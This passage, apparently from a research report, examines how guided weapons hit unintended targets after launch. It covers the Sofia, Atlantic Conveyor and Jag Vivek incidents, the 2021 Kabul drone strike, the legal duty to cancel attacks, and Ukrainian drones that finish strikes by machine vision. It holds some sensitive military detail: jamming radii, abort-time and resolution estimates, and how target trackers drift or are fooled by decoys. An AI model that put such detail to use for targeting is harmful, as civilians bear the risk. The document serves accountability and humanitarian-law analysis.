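NATO's commanders reviewed the Sofia incident. Bulgaria asked for radar equipment that could identify aircraft and said it would mark its western border with lights to help pilots navigate. It also planned to offer NATO an air corridor 70 to 90 miles wide on its side of the border. Lights might keep a pilot out of Bulgaria, but they have no effect on a missile that has lost its radar signal. The interior minister, Bogomil Bonev, said Bulgaria would sue the pilot for damage to the house.

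### What the safeguards cost

A smaller search area gives the seeker fewer objects to confuse with the target. If other ships are scattered at random, the chance that at least one of them lies inside the area is

p = 1 − e^(−ρπR²)

where ρ is the number of other ships per square kilometre and R the radius of the area. For the full-range Harpoon shot, with R at 3.5 km and an assumed one other ship per 500 square kilometres, p is about 7%. Halving the radius cuts it to 2%. But the smaller circle covers only a quarter of the sea that the target could have reached, so if the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger circle, the missile fails to find it three times out of four.

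Crews can usually do better than this by aiming ahead of the ship, because most ships hold a steady course. They can also fire from half the distance, which gives the target half the time to move and makes the smaller circle sufficient, but this brings the aircraft closer to the ship's defences. Pentagon rules on homing weapons also rely on tactics that keep unselected objects out of the basket.

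A smaller search area might well have spared Atlantic Conveyor, since Blaker placed her at the edge of the area the missiles searched. It would also have left Hermes, with far more people aboard, as the largest ship in front of the missiles. Preventing a missile from switching targets makes it more likely to hit the one the crew selected, which in this case would probably have killed more people.

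Clearing the area works well on a test range, where finding a freighter only delays the shot. In war, a crew cannot order neutral ships to leave, and the target can move or shoot back while the crew identifies every contact. The check also goes out of date, so someone has to keep watching the area until the launch.

Some anti-radar missiles store the radar's position and fly on to it after the signal stops. The United States later fitted some of its HARMs with satellite positioning for this purpose, and to let crews confine the missile to a set zone. Like other weapons flown to coordinates, such a missile misses a target that has moved, and the stored position may be inaccurate if the seeker received the signal only briefly. An anti-ship seeker can similarly predict where a lost ship should be and reject echoes from elsewhere, but it then tends to lose ships that turn hard behind their chaff,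 as ships under missile attack often do.

Self-destruction limits how far a lost missile can travel. If the missile that hit Sofia had destroyed itself soon after the signal stopped, the debris would probably have fallen well short of the city. But radar crews could defeat a missile that always did this by switching off for a few seconds. The Israeli Harpy partly avoids this problem by breaking off its dive and circling when a radar stops transmitting. Neither measure would have helped Jag Vivek, because both depend on the missile detecting that it has no target, and the Harpoon's seeker had a strong echo to follow.

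### Whether a person selected what the missile hit

In all three incidents, a person had selected a target. The Argentine pilots selected the largest echo, but the missiles hit a different ship. The Navy pilot selected a hulk, but the missile hit a freighter. The NATO pilot selected a radar, but the missile hit a house.

Blaker's wording could support the claim that a person selected Atlantic Conveyor. If the target was the carrier battle group, the Argentine pilots selected it, and the seekers only settled which ship in the group the missiles would hit. Attackers may sometimes treat a group of military objects as one target. But they then have to verify every ship in the group, because the missile might hit any of them, and the pilots had looked at three echoes on a radar screen. On Brooks's reconstruction, the seekers applied the same criterion as the pilots, which was size, but the choice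 of ship was still made in the seekers. That is where what Sari calls individuation, confirming which object the weapon will hit, took place.

Only a description like "a large ship in this area" covers both the hulk that was the intended target and the Jag Vivek, which the missile hit. The Navy would never have approved an attack on a target described that broadly. It considered the shot safe only because it believed the hulk was the only ship there, so a seeker looking for any large ship would find the right one. Clearing the range was therefore part of selecting the target, even though the pilot took no part in it.

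The Sofia house raises a simpler issue, because neither a person nor a seeker selected it. The missile hit it much as a shell that flies too far hits a house behind its target, and the relevant human decision was whether to fire in that direction.

A person who selects a target determines what a homing missile hits only if nothing else in the basket fits the seeker's settings as well or better. Otherwise the person has selected an area and a target profile, and what the missile hits depends on which objects are there. People are still responsible, since they chose the settings and when to fire. But the responsibility falls heavily on whoever checked the basket, and a pilot firing from beyond visual range can seldom do that alone. On the Pacific range, the staff responsible for this check had, by the captain's account, told him 40 minutes earlier that he was clear.

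## The Kabul strike of 2021 and the doctrine of watching until impact

The American crew flying a drone over Kabul on 29 August 2021 had a much better view than the pilots who fired the Exocets, the Harpoon and the HARM, who could not see what their missiles were about to hit. The crew and their analysts followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours, had live video of it when they fired, and could probably still move the missile's aim point in flight. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the driver turned out to be an aid worker.

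NATO doctrine and several national manuals specify who has to look at a target and when. The Kabul strike was an American operation under American rules, but US forces follow much the same steps, so the doctrine is a fair standard for judging the strike.

### What doctrine requires before an engagement

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), usually cited as AJP-3.9, describes a slow and a fast version of the targeting process, and Sari analyses both.

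Planners use the slower, deliberate cycle for targets they know about in advance. The North Atlantic Council, where member states decide alliance policy, first sets the kinds of targets that staff may consider. Staff then find and describe candidates, which go onto the Candidate Target List. Reviewers check the intelligence on each candidate, its legal status, and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. Planners assess proportionality later, around the time they match weapons to targets. The targets that pass review go onto the Joint Prioritized Target List, which headquarters sends to the units that will carry out the attacks.

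Positive identification comes after all this, just before the unit attacks. It is a narrow check because it does not cover whether the reviewers were right to validate the target.

The fast version, called dynamic targeting, is for targets that turn up too late for the deliberate cycle. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. A crew detects an object, establishes where and what it is, keeps it under observation, gets a weapon and an approval, attacks, and studies the result. Tracking has to continue until the attack, because the approval covers only the object the crew has been watching. If a car disappears under a bridge and a similar one comes out, the crew has to identify it again. According to US doctrine, quoted by Sari, dynamic targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail" as others.

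National manuals add duties to these steps. The British manual requires commanders to review target lists as circumstances change, so a place on the list is never sufficient on its own. The Norwegian rule on identifying a person again after losing sight of them addresses a different danger, that the crew is now watching someone else even though the approval is still valid.

Neither of the two sequences Sari describes includes a further check between release and impact. Crews with laser-guided weapons still watch the target after release because they have to hold the laser on it, and some air forces have made a practice of using this time to divert weapons at the last second.

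### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. At a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said that in the 36 hours before the strike his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Some of them conflicted. The intelligence repeatedly indicated that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla.

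As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K. At 8.52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there and its occupants collected a bag. The strike team followed the car from then on. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a Californian aid organisation and had stopped to collect his boss's laptop. He spent the day driving colleagues around and filling water containers to take home.

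The analysts interpreted almost all of this as preparation for an attack. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages that the New York Times obtained by suing Central Command. The pages show that analysts decided a package in the car was explosives because of its "careful handling and size", and that an "erratic route" meant the driver was avoiding cameras. The original clue was also weak, because the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan and appears constantly in threat reports (Just Security, *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*).

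The warning may have been accurate. Militants fired rockets at the airport the next day from a spot about 200 metres from the suspected compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, the military never tracked the car the intelligence was about.

A reporter asked McKenzie whether the team had confused two cars during the day. The team had not, because the missile hit the car it had selected that morning. Positive identification in the narrow sense of AJP-3.9 therefore worked, and the Norwegian rule on losing sight of a person would have changed nothing. The team succeeded at what Sari calls individuation, but it had been wrong for eight hours about what the car was, and better tracking would only have made the missile more likely to hit the wrong man.

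At 4.51 p.m. Ahmadi backed into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. Gulf News' *Botched drone strike in Kabul started with wrong car* (2021) reports that the rules of engagement required "reasonable certainty" that the target was genuine and that the strike would harm no civilians. The team had some sensible reasons to fire there. The car was stationary, the walls would shield people on the street, and the crew could set the missile to detonate inside the vehicle. A later shot in traffic might have killed more bystanders. One person told investigators that new intelligence indicated the airport attack had been postponed until the next day, but the team was afraid of losing the car.

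The missile hit at 4.53. McKenzie said at his briefing that this was "not a rushed strike", but later spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions are accurate, because the team had eight hours to study the car but only about two minutes to study the courtyard.

### The last two and a half minutes

In *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike*, Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (2022) describe footage from two of the Reapers. They think the missile was probably launched about 21 seconds before the explosion, when one of the videos shakes. An official had earlier said only that the missile's flight took less than a minute.

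Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the main review. He found that a child was visible two minutes before launch. According to Just Security, he later told the Times that four adults and two children were in view nine seconds before launch. The missile hit 21 seconds after launch. The evidence about those 21 seconds comes from anonymous sources quoted by Gulf News and in CNN's *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* (2021).

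| Time before impact | What happened | What could still have prevented the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 min 20 s | A child is visible in the courtyard | Holding fire |
| About 30 s | Four adults and two children are in view | Holding fire |
| About 21 s | Probable launch | |
| Soon after launch | Operators see figures, most likely children, approaching the car (Gulf News) | Possibly moving the laser, if there was somewhere empty to send the missile |
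| Last few seconds | The CIA warns that civilians, possibly children, are there (CNN) | Probably nothing |

The children in the first two rows were visible before anyone fired, so no special technique was needed to save them, but nobody noticed them. According to the NZ Herald, Said told reporters that the presence of a child was "100 per cent not obvious; you have to be looking for it". The picture with the better angle into the courtyard was grainy and black-and-white, and people's height is hard to judge from overhead. Yet within about three hours of the strike, analysts who went through the footage frame by frame had counted three dead children. Just Security asks why the team had nobody trained and present to look for children, after critics had complained of exactly this for two decades. The bomb operator at Grdelica was similarly watching his aim point while the train approached.

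The earlier mistake about the car also made this one more likely. An official took the man who shut the gate behind Ahmadi for part of the plot, but he was Ahmadi's cousin and a former contractor for the US military. A team that expects plotters in a courtyard has less reason to wonder whether a small blurred figure is a child coming out to meet the car, which is what relatives say happened.

Accounts of the missile's flight disagree. Gulf News reports that the operators saw figures, most likely children, but that it was too late. McKenzie said that the team believed the area was clear when it struck, and found "partially obscured forms" only when it reviewed the footage. The CIA was watching through its own drone. CNN's three sources said the agency's warning came after launch, while Just Security understood that its analysts had indications of children earlier but failed to pass this information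 to the operators in time. The full reports could settle this, but Said's is classified, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) also contains classified information.

Said's public findings are in a one-page fact sheet, the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). After interviewing 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, he found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians beforehand. At his briefing he also suggested a "red team" to challenge the prevailing interpretation. This might well have saved Ahmadi, because the team would have had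 eight hours to raise doubts, but it would have been little use during the missile's 21 seconds of flight. Of the published recommendations, only better information sharing applies to that period.

### Steering a missile away

American crews call diverting a weapon after release to a place where it will do no harm "shift cold". With a laser-guided weapon, they do this by moving the laser spot.

BBC's *How "shift cold" works* quotes a US Department of Defense account of a diverted strike. On 9 September 2015, a coalition drone released a weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi in Syria. When a motorcycle carrying civilians approached, the crew chose an empty field nearby and steered the weapon into it. TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact* (2014) describes an Israeli military video in which a crew appears to do the same over Gaza after civilians enter the area.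 Both examples come from the armed forces concerned, which have more reason to publicise successful diversions than failed ones. They establish that crews can divert a weapon after release, but not how often the attempt succeeds.

According to a Just Security article, the tactic depends on the weapon's flight time, how quickly it can turn, and the size of its warhead. A long flight gives civilians more time to wander in, but also gives the crew more time to react. A missile can usually turn faster than a bomb, which steers with tail fins as it falls. A 2,000-pound bomb has to land much further from civilians than a Hellfire, whose warhead often weighs less than 20 pounds.

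These conditions can be put together in a rough formula for the last part of the flight, in which a diversion no longer works:

t = t_r + √(2s/a)

where t_r is the crew's reaction time, s the distance by which the point of impact has to move, and a the weapon's sideways acceleration. Suppose a crew needs three seconds to react. If a small missile has to move 60 m and can accelerate at 30 m/s², the last five seconds are beyond recall. If a heavy bomb has to move 300 m at 10 m/s², it is nearly the last 11. A child running at 3 m/s covers 15 m in five seconds, enough to get from a door to a parked car. No crew, however attentive, could protect that child by diverting the missile.

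Reapers' Hellfires normally home on laser light, and in the Kabul footage a laser range finder stays on for the final half-minute, which is consistent with a crew guiding the missile by laser. On these assumptions, the crew could have turned the missile during the first 16 of its 21 seconds. If the operators did see children soon after launch, the missile's limited ability to turn does not explain why it was too late. They may have needed far longer than three seconds to recognise blurred shapes as children. They may also have had nowhere safe to send the missile. The crew in Syria had an empty field, but the courtyard in Kabul was surrounded by houses and children were walking in the street outside, so moving the point of impact 60 m could have killed another family.

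A crew therefore needs to choose, before it fires, empty ground where it could divert the missile. If none is within reach, the crew should treat the missile as one it cannot recall, and be as sure of who is in the courtyard as it would need to be before firing a shell.

Diverting the missile in Kabul would have saved the children at that moment, but it would not have corrected the mistake about Ahmadi. The team would still have believed he was carrying a bomb and might have fired again when he drove off.

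### Whether the duty to cancel ends at release

A crew that sees children while the missile is in flight has a good reason to divert it, but whether it has a legal duty to do so depends on how long the duty to cancel lasts. Schmitt and Widmar (2014), in *On Target*, note that the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I but accepts nearly all of its targeting rules as binding custom.

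Those who think the duty ends at release can point out that nobody can recall a bullet or a shell, and no state considers them unlawful for that reason. If the duty to cancel applied to ammunition in flight, gunners would breach it whenever a civilian stepped into the path of a shell. On this view, the more natural reading is that "cancel" applies to people who have yet to fire and "suspend" to people with more rounds to fire. The Protocol's definition of an attack also supports this reading, because it refers to acts of violence, and a gunner's act is over once the gun has fired.

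The argument holds for guns but not for every weapon. A gunner has no duty to recall a shell because that is impossible. A crew guiding a missile by laser is still taking part in the violence until the guidance ends, and the missile will probably miss if they stop. It would be strange if they could watch a child climb into the car and lawfully keep the laser on it, on the grounds that they had already fired.

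The duty more plausibly ends at the last abort point, which comes at firing for a shell but only seconds before impact for a laser-guided missile. This reading explains why shells are lawful without a special exception, and it agrees with the customary rule that a party must do everything feasible to cancel. It also fits Schmitt and Widmar's analysis. They treat the execution of an attack as a separate element from the choice of target and weapon, with its own rules, and an attack is lawful only if it satisfies the rules on every element.

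State practice gives this reading less support than one might expect. The Pentagon's account of the Shaddadi strike says that the crew "elected" to shift cold, which suggests a choice. The word may not be significant, since press statements are not drafted as legal opinions, but successful diversions alone don't show that armed forces consider them compulsory, as a customary rule would require.

The words "becomes apparent" create a more serious difficulty. The duty has no effect if nobody is watching, so the rule taken alone gives a commander a perverse reason to use weapons without cameras, or to have the crew look away after launch. The duties of constant care and verification limit this, because an attacker cannot satisfy them by deliberately staying ignorant. Even with these duties, people cannot supervise a weapon without a camera, so almost everything has to depend on what they foresee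 before launch.

Kabul raises a different problem with the same words. People were watching video that showed children, but by Said's account no one noticed the child who was visible two minutes before launch. If "apparent" means what the crew actually noticed, the least attentive crews have the lightest duty. If it means whatever an analyst can find later by reviewing the video frame by frame, hardly any crew could comply. A workable standard falls between the two and covers what a crew would have noticed if one member's job had been to look for civilians.

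By that standard, saying that the child was easy to miss does not fully answer the charge. It also matters that whoever organised the strike team decided to fire without an observer. Said may have dealt with this in his classified report. The fact sheet gives no reasoning for its conclusion that no law was violated, though it recommends reviewing the procedures for finding civilians.

### Whether attackers must choose a weapon they can recall

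Neither Additional Protocol I nor the ICRC's list of customary rules requires a commander to use a recallable weapon whenever one is available. States have occasionally regulated what weapons do once they are out of human control. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907, for example, forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their mark, but it still allows crews to fire torpedoes they cannot call back.

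The nearest thing to a requirement to use weapons that a crew can recall is the duty to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons. In their 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, experts convened at Harvard found no general obligation to use precision-guided weapons, but thought that in some attacks nothing else would satisfy the rules on protecting civilians. The same reasoning applies to weapons that can be recalled. The choice hardly matters on an empty desert road, but on a street where people come and go, a commander who could use either kind of weapon at similar risk to the crew would struggle to justify the one that nobody can stop.

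That last condition often fails because guiding a missile to impact can expose an aircraft or forward observer to enemy fire. A force with few recallable missiles may also want to save them for attacks near civilians, which is a reasonable precaution.

A strict rule favouring recallable weapons would sometimes increase the danger. In the example above, the crew cannot divert the heavy bomb in its last 11 seconds. A fire-and-forget missile launched from close range might hit four seconds after launch, so a passer-by would have much less time to walk into the blast after the last human decision.

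## Drones in Ukraine that fly the last stretch by machine vision

Drone pilots in Ukraine can usually call off an attack after starting it, but they lose that ability when the enemy jams the radio link. They fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that carry an explosive and send live video to the pilot. Many of these drones now have machine-vision software that can finish the attack after the video fails. An onboard computer analyses the camera's picture and uses the result to steer.

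### Why jamming led to the software

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a drone and its pilot use, which drowns out both the pilot's commands and the drone's video feed. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 m, and larger stations disrupt links over much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones in the same airspace.

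Pilots told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots succeed only 30 to 50% of the time. Jamming is only part of the reason. The drones are also hard to fly by hand, and the signal can lag by two or three seconds, long enough for a truck to turn off the road.

The portable jammers are a particular problem because they cut the link in the last 200 to 300 m of the flight. At 25 m/s, the speed assumed earlier for the attack on the pickup, a drone crosses that stretch in 8 to 12 seconds. If the pilot hands control to software before the drone reaches it, the drone no longer needs the link there. According to the military news site Trench Art, Ukrainian units adopted such software on a large scale for FPV drones in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

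Russian pilots have the same reason to want machine-vision guidance, since Ukraine jams their drones too. In *KI am Schlachtfeld*, an article for the Austrian newspaper Kronen Zeitung, Fuchs (2026) reports that both sides use large numbers of drones that increasingly fly with the help of AI.

### From the pilot's mark to the strike

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law in a field outside Kyiv. The drone had the company's TFL-1 guidance module, which can steer for the last 500 m. A pilot with the call sign Professor flew the drone by control stick and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on. Professor let go of the stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

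In each attack, the pilot finds an object on the video and marks it. The software then searches every new frame for that object and keeps the drone on course toward it. The software runs entirely on the drone, so the drone flies on if the link fails.

A pilot can sometimes keep some control after handing over. With VGI-9, another Ukrainian system, pilots can still make small corrections while the link holds, and CSIS writes that operators can generally override the autonomous functions. In such cases, the pilot can abort until the link fails or the drone is too close to turn away. If the pilot hands over at 500 m and the jamming starts at 300 m, the pilot has 8 seconds to notice a passer-by and break off, or no time if a larger jammer has already cut the link. How long a Ukrainian pilot stays in control therefore depends partly on the enemy's jammers, and the pilot may not know where they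 are.

A slow signal also shortens that time. In the earlier example, the last abort point was 75 m for a pilot who needs three seconds to react. A lag of two or three seconds moves it to 125 or 150 m, even without jamming.

The makers of these drones call them fire-and-forget. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* applies the term to what happens after the target has been found and locked. Technically, this is lock-on after launch, since the drone is already in the air. But handing control to the software is the decision that corresponds to firing, and the pilot can see what the software has marked and refuse to hand over. Lock-on before launch gives a missile crew the same safeguard.

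### Following a patch of image and recognising a class of object

Software can follow a target in two ways. The first uses a tracker, which stores the appearance of the image patch that the pilot marked and looks for the best match near the same place in the next frame. It keeps updating the stored patch because the object looks larger as the drone approaches. The tracker has no information about what the object is, so it would follow a haystack as well as a tank. CSIS describes VGI-9 in these terms, as a system that locks on to a point the pilot has selected.

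A recogniser compares the picture with categories it learned from many example images. ZIR, a third Ukrainian system, can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. This list serves as a target profile. It is unclear why civilian cars are included, since the software could use the category to rule them out as targets or to attack soldiers travelling in them.

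The difference between a tracker and a recogniser matters most when the target disappears. A tracker can only look for similar pixels near where the patch was, so it switches to another vehicle only by mistake. A recogniser can search the whole picture for another truck and attack that one instead. Whoever writes the software decides whether it may do this. If it may, the pilot has in effect approved any truck in view, just as the Navy pilot near Hawaii had approved any large ship in the search area.

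Some modules, such as the TFL-1, combine an algorithm that follows the target with a neural network that keeps redrawing the target's outline. A member of the company's test team told NPR that the network can recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. That ability may only help the tracker stay on the right vehicle, so it does not show that a TFL-1 drone ever chooses a replacement target.

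The software can also recognise a target before the pilot has decided what to strike. Martyshchenko's 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), quotes someone who praises the software for detecting a target a kilometre away and putting a square around it when the user may not see it at all. This helps the pilot search, but a pilot who accepts the square without being able to make out what is in it has not verified the target.

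How much a pilot can make out depends on how much ground each pixel covers:

w = 2D tan(φ/2) / N

where w is the width that one pixel covers, D the distance, φ the camera's angle of view and N the number of pixels across the picture. With an assumed zoomed view of 30° and 640 pixels, each pixel covers 42 cm at 500 m. A 5 m truck is then 12 pixels long, and a person is one pixel wide and four tall. The pilot can tell that there is a vehicle, but not whether the person beside it is carrying a rifle or a shopping bag. At 100 m the same person is 6 pixels wide and 20 tall, which might be enough, but by then the drone may be inside the jammed zone. Pilots can partly solve this by having a reconnaissance drone with a better camera watch the target from above.

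### Named systems and their status in late 2026

The Fourth Law's module is the best documented. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told Litnarovych, a reporter for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, that the company had first supplied it to several combat brigades. He said the manufacturer Vyriy then made it standard on one of Vyriy's most common FPV drones in September 2025. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, a brigade commander, told dev.ua that his pilots had used the module since March 2025 and that it "really works". He is a user rather than a seller, but his remark appeared alongside the company's comments on its investors. NPR reported that dozens of units were flying the company's own drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, by October 2026.

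State approval has helped the guidance module spread. Ukraine gives approved equipment a catalogue code, which lets units buy it through official channels. Smith (2026) reports in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* that another drone with the module, the UB60D, received its code in April 2026. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* lists a Lupynis with a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias, with a range of up to 30 km. The manufacturer says the guidance adds about 10% to the cost of a drone.

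The trade site DroneXL (2026) writes that guidance over the last stretch was standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025. That would be very fast growth, since according to CSIS, Ukraine bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million. "Standard practice" probably means the software was common, not that every drone had it.

The Hornet is an American-made fixed-wing weapon with a range of more than 200 km. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Janes lists the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but Rozouvan does not report whether a person approves each target. DroneXL found that Ukraine leaves the choice of target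 to people when drones fly deep into Russia, because they spend hours over civilian areas. It is unclear whether this practice covers the Hornet.

Evidence on Russian systems is thinner. In *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, Murdoch (2026) reports a warning from the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov that Russia's long-range Geran drones now compare the ground below with stored map images. This makes the drones less dependent on satellite signals, which Ukraine can jam. This kind of navigation does not involve a pilot marking a target on video, so a Geran using it is closer to a weapon flown to coordinates.

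| System | What the software does | Distance flown without a pilot | Use and price | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 | Follows a target that the pilot has marked | Last 400–500 m | Dozens of units; $50–100 per module | Manufacturer for price; press reports for distance and units |
| VGI-9 | Follows a point that the pilot has marked | No figure | Among the most widely used | Drone manufacturers, in interviews with CSIS |
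| ZIR | Recognises classes of object and locks on from 1 km | Up to 3 km | No figure | CSIS's case study of the manufacturer |
| Hornet | Detects, tracks and engages targets | No figure for the terminal phase | More than 10,000 in three months | Defence source and Janes |
| Geran | Navigates by stored images of terrain | Not comparable | No figure | Ukrainian defence adviser |

A drone flying at 25 m/s covers 500 m in 20 seconds but takes two minutes to cover 3 km, long enough for a pedestrian to walk 168 m. No pilot can check from the video who might reach a target in that time.

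### Hit rates with and without the software

CSIS puts the drones' success rate at around 10 to 20% without machine-vision software and 70 to 80% with it. The study is independent, but it relies on interviews with officials and manufacturers and does not describe a controlled trial. Pilots may have saved the drones with the software for easier targets, or better crews may have flown them. CSIS also notes that success means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not at a particular point on it. A strike that close can disable a truck, but it may also hit someone standing a few metres away.

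CSIS says machine vision multiplies the success rate by three to four, although its own percentages imply a factor of 3.5 to 8. The manufacturer of the TFL-1 claims a factor of two to four. Both can be right because the gain depends on the pilot's skill. A novice who goes from 15% to 75% improves fivefold, while a skilled pilot who goes from 40% to 75% does not quite double the rate.

The highest figure comes from a very small trial. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reports that one unit's first ten test launches with the TFL-1 all hit their targets. If the true hit rate were 74%, ten launches would still all hit about one time in twenty, so the result is consistent with CSIS's range.

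The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence counted a much larger number of hits, 819,737 confirmed by video in 2025, almost a third of them on people, according to Military Times (2026). This total does not help with the comparison. It excludes drones that missed, so it cannot be used to calculate a hit rate, and it does not separate strikes completed by software from those flown by hand. The count comes from a scheme that awards units points for confirmed hits, which gives them no incentive to report hitting the wrong target.

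### How the software fails

When smoke, a tree or another vehicle hides the target, the tracker has no patch to match. Depending on its design, it can keep flying towards where the object should be, search again, or return control to the pilot, which only works if the link is up. A new search can lock onto a similar vehicle, as in the earlier example of the pickup.

Drift is harder to notice because nothing disappears. The stored patch usually includes some of the background, and each update can add a little more of it. If a truck is parked against a shed, the tracker can slide from the truck to the shed over a few dozen frames without registering a loss. A pilot who is still watching can correct this.

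Two vehicles of the same model look alike to a tracker, and often to a recogniser. Better recognition therefore reduces the risk of hitting a tractor, but not of hitting the neighbour's pickup instead of the mortar crew's.

CSIS lists decoys, camouflage, fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns among the conditions that degrade recognition, but gives no error rates for them. It also says the software can detect some decoys that fool the human eye. Developers respond to these conditions by retraining their models on recent footage, which makes past tests less informative and raises the question of when a changed model needs a new legal review.

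Even a tracker that works perfectly does not react when a target surrenders or civilians arrive. Software could in principle detect raised hands or a small figure and break off the strike, but CSIS mentions no such function in its accounts of the TFL-1 and VGI-9. Soldiers do surrender to drones in this war. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up. Almost a third of recorded hits are on people, so it matters whether a pilot can see a surrender and act on it.

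### Strikes in which the scene changed after lock-on

Neither CSIS's case studies of ZIR, VGI-9 and the TFL-1 nor NPR's account of the test near Kyiv includes a strike in which the target or its surroundings changed after lock-on. The ministry's total cannot confirm one either. The lack of a confirmed case is little evidence of how often such changes happen, because a case would be hard to prove.

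An investigator would need to know that software was steering the drone, what the scene looked like at the handover, and how it had changed by impact. When jamming cuts the link, the pilot's recording stops before the scene changes, and the explosion normally destroys anything stored on board. A second drone might film the whole attack from above, but its video would not show when the pilot handed over control. The military unit holds both recordings and has more reason to publish video of a burning tank than of a doubtful strike. At Grdelica and in Kabul, by contrast, the video survived, and outsiders could compare it with the official account.

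Even a low rate would produce a fair number of cases. If software completed one in ten of the hits that Ukraine recorded in 2025, and in one in a thousand of those a civilian approached the target or the tracker switched to another vehicle, that would be about 80 strikes in a year. Both fractions are guesses, but they show that the problem could be real even without confirmed cases.

### Whether the software reduces stray hits

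Supporters of the software can argue that it protects civilians. A radio-controlled drone that loses its link still carries a live explosive and may come down anywhere. If software takes it to the target instead, it does not fall on someone's house. It also takes fewer drones to destroy each target. At a success rate p, the average number of failed drones for each success is

f = (1 − p) / p

At a 15% success rate, the middle of CSIS's range for drones without the software, 5.7 drones fail for every one that succeeds. At a 75% success rate with the software, 0.33 fail for every one that succeeds, a 17-fold reduction. If failed drones are equally dangerous with and without the software, stray harm per target destroyed also falls 17-fold.

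The two kinds of failure may not be equally dangerous. A jammed drone often crashes at a roughly random spot, while a drone that has switched to the wrong car hits that car. Suppose that anyone within 10 m of an explosion is a casualty, and that a civilian car holds 1.5 people on average. In a village with 500 people outdoors per square kilometre, a random crash would injure or kill 0.16 people on average, so hitting a car is about ten times worse. Because the software reduces failures 17-fold, it would still cause fewer casualties even if every one of its failures hit a civilian car.

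In open country with ten people per square kilometre, a random crash does far less harm, hurting 0.003 people on average. The software's benefit would disappear there if only about 3% of its failures ended in civilian cars. Civilian cars are also rarer there, though, and the total harm is small either way. On balance the argument holds for stray drones, but nobody seems to have measured how often failed drones of either kind hurt anyone.

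It is weaker as an argument about civilian harm overall. An army with more effective drones will probably attack more targets rather than launch fewer drones. Out of 100 launches, failures fall from 85 to 25, but successful strikes rise from 15 to 75. Each successful strike can harm people near the target, and some targets will have been chosen wrongly. Accurate guidance does not protect the victims of a mistaken identification, as the strike on the Corolla in Kabul showed.

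The argument also depends on the alternative being a drone with a radio link. Ukrainian units increasingly use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without a signal that can be jammed. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. With a cable, the pilot sees video until impact and can abort until seconds before the strike. Near civilians, a cable drone is clearly the better choice where it and machine vision would both work, and the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons also favours it.

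Cables add weight, can snag or break, and limit the drone's range to the length of the spool. A Hornet cannot trail one for 200 km. Unlike a cable, machine-vision software also helps inexperienced pilots and makes fast-moving targets easier to hit. The argument that the software protects people is therefore strongest beyond a cable's reach, where the fair comparison may be with a drone that destroys itself when it loses its link.

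### What Ukrainian guidance asks of operators

The Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call publishes *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law*, which sets out how Ukraine's armed forces should use unmanned systems. Its provisions are recommendations to operators and commanders, not orders, and include much more checking during the attack than the NATO doctrine described earlier.

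Before launch, the crew should have a clearly identified military objective, confirmed where feasible by at least two independent sources. A checklist also requires that the operator retain the final decision on engagement and that emergency modes, such as return to base or self-neutralisation, be active. If any point is not met, the crew may launch only with a superior commander's authorisation.

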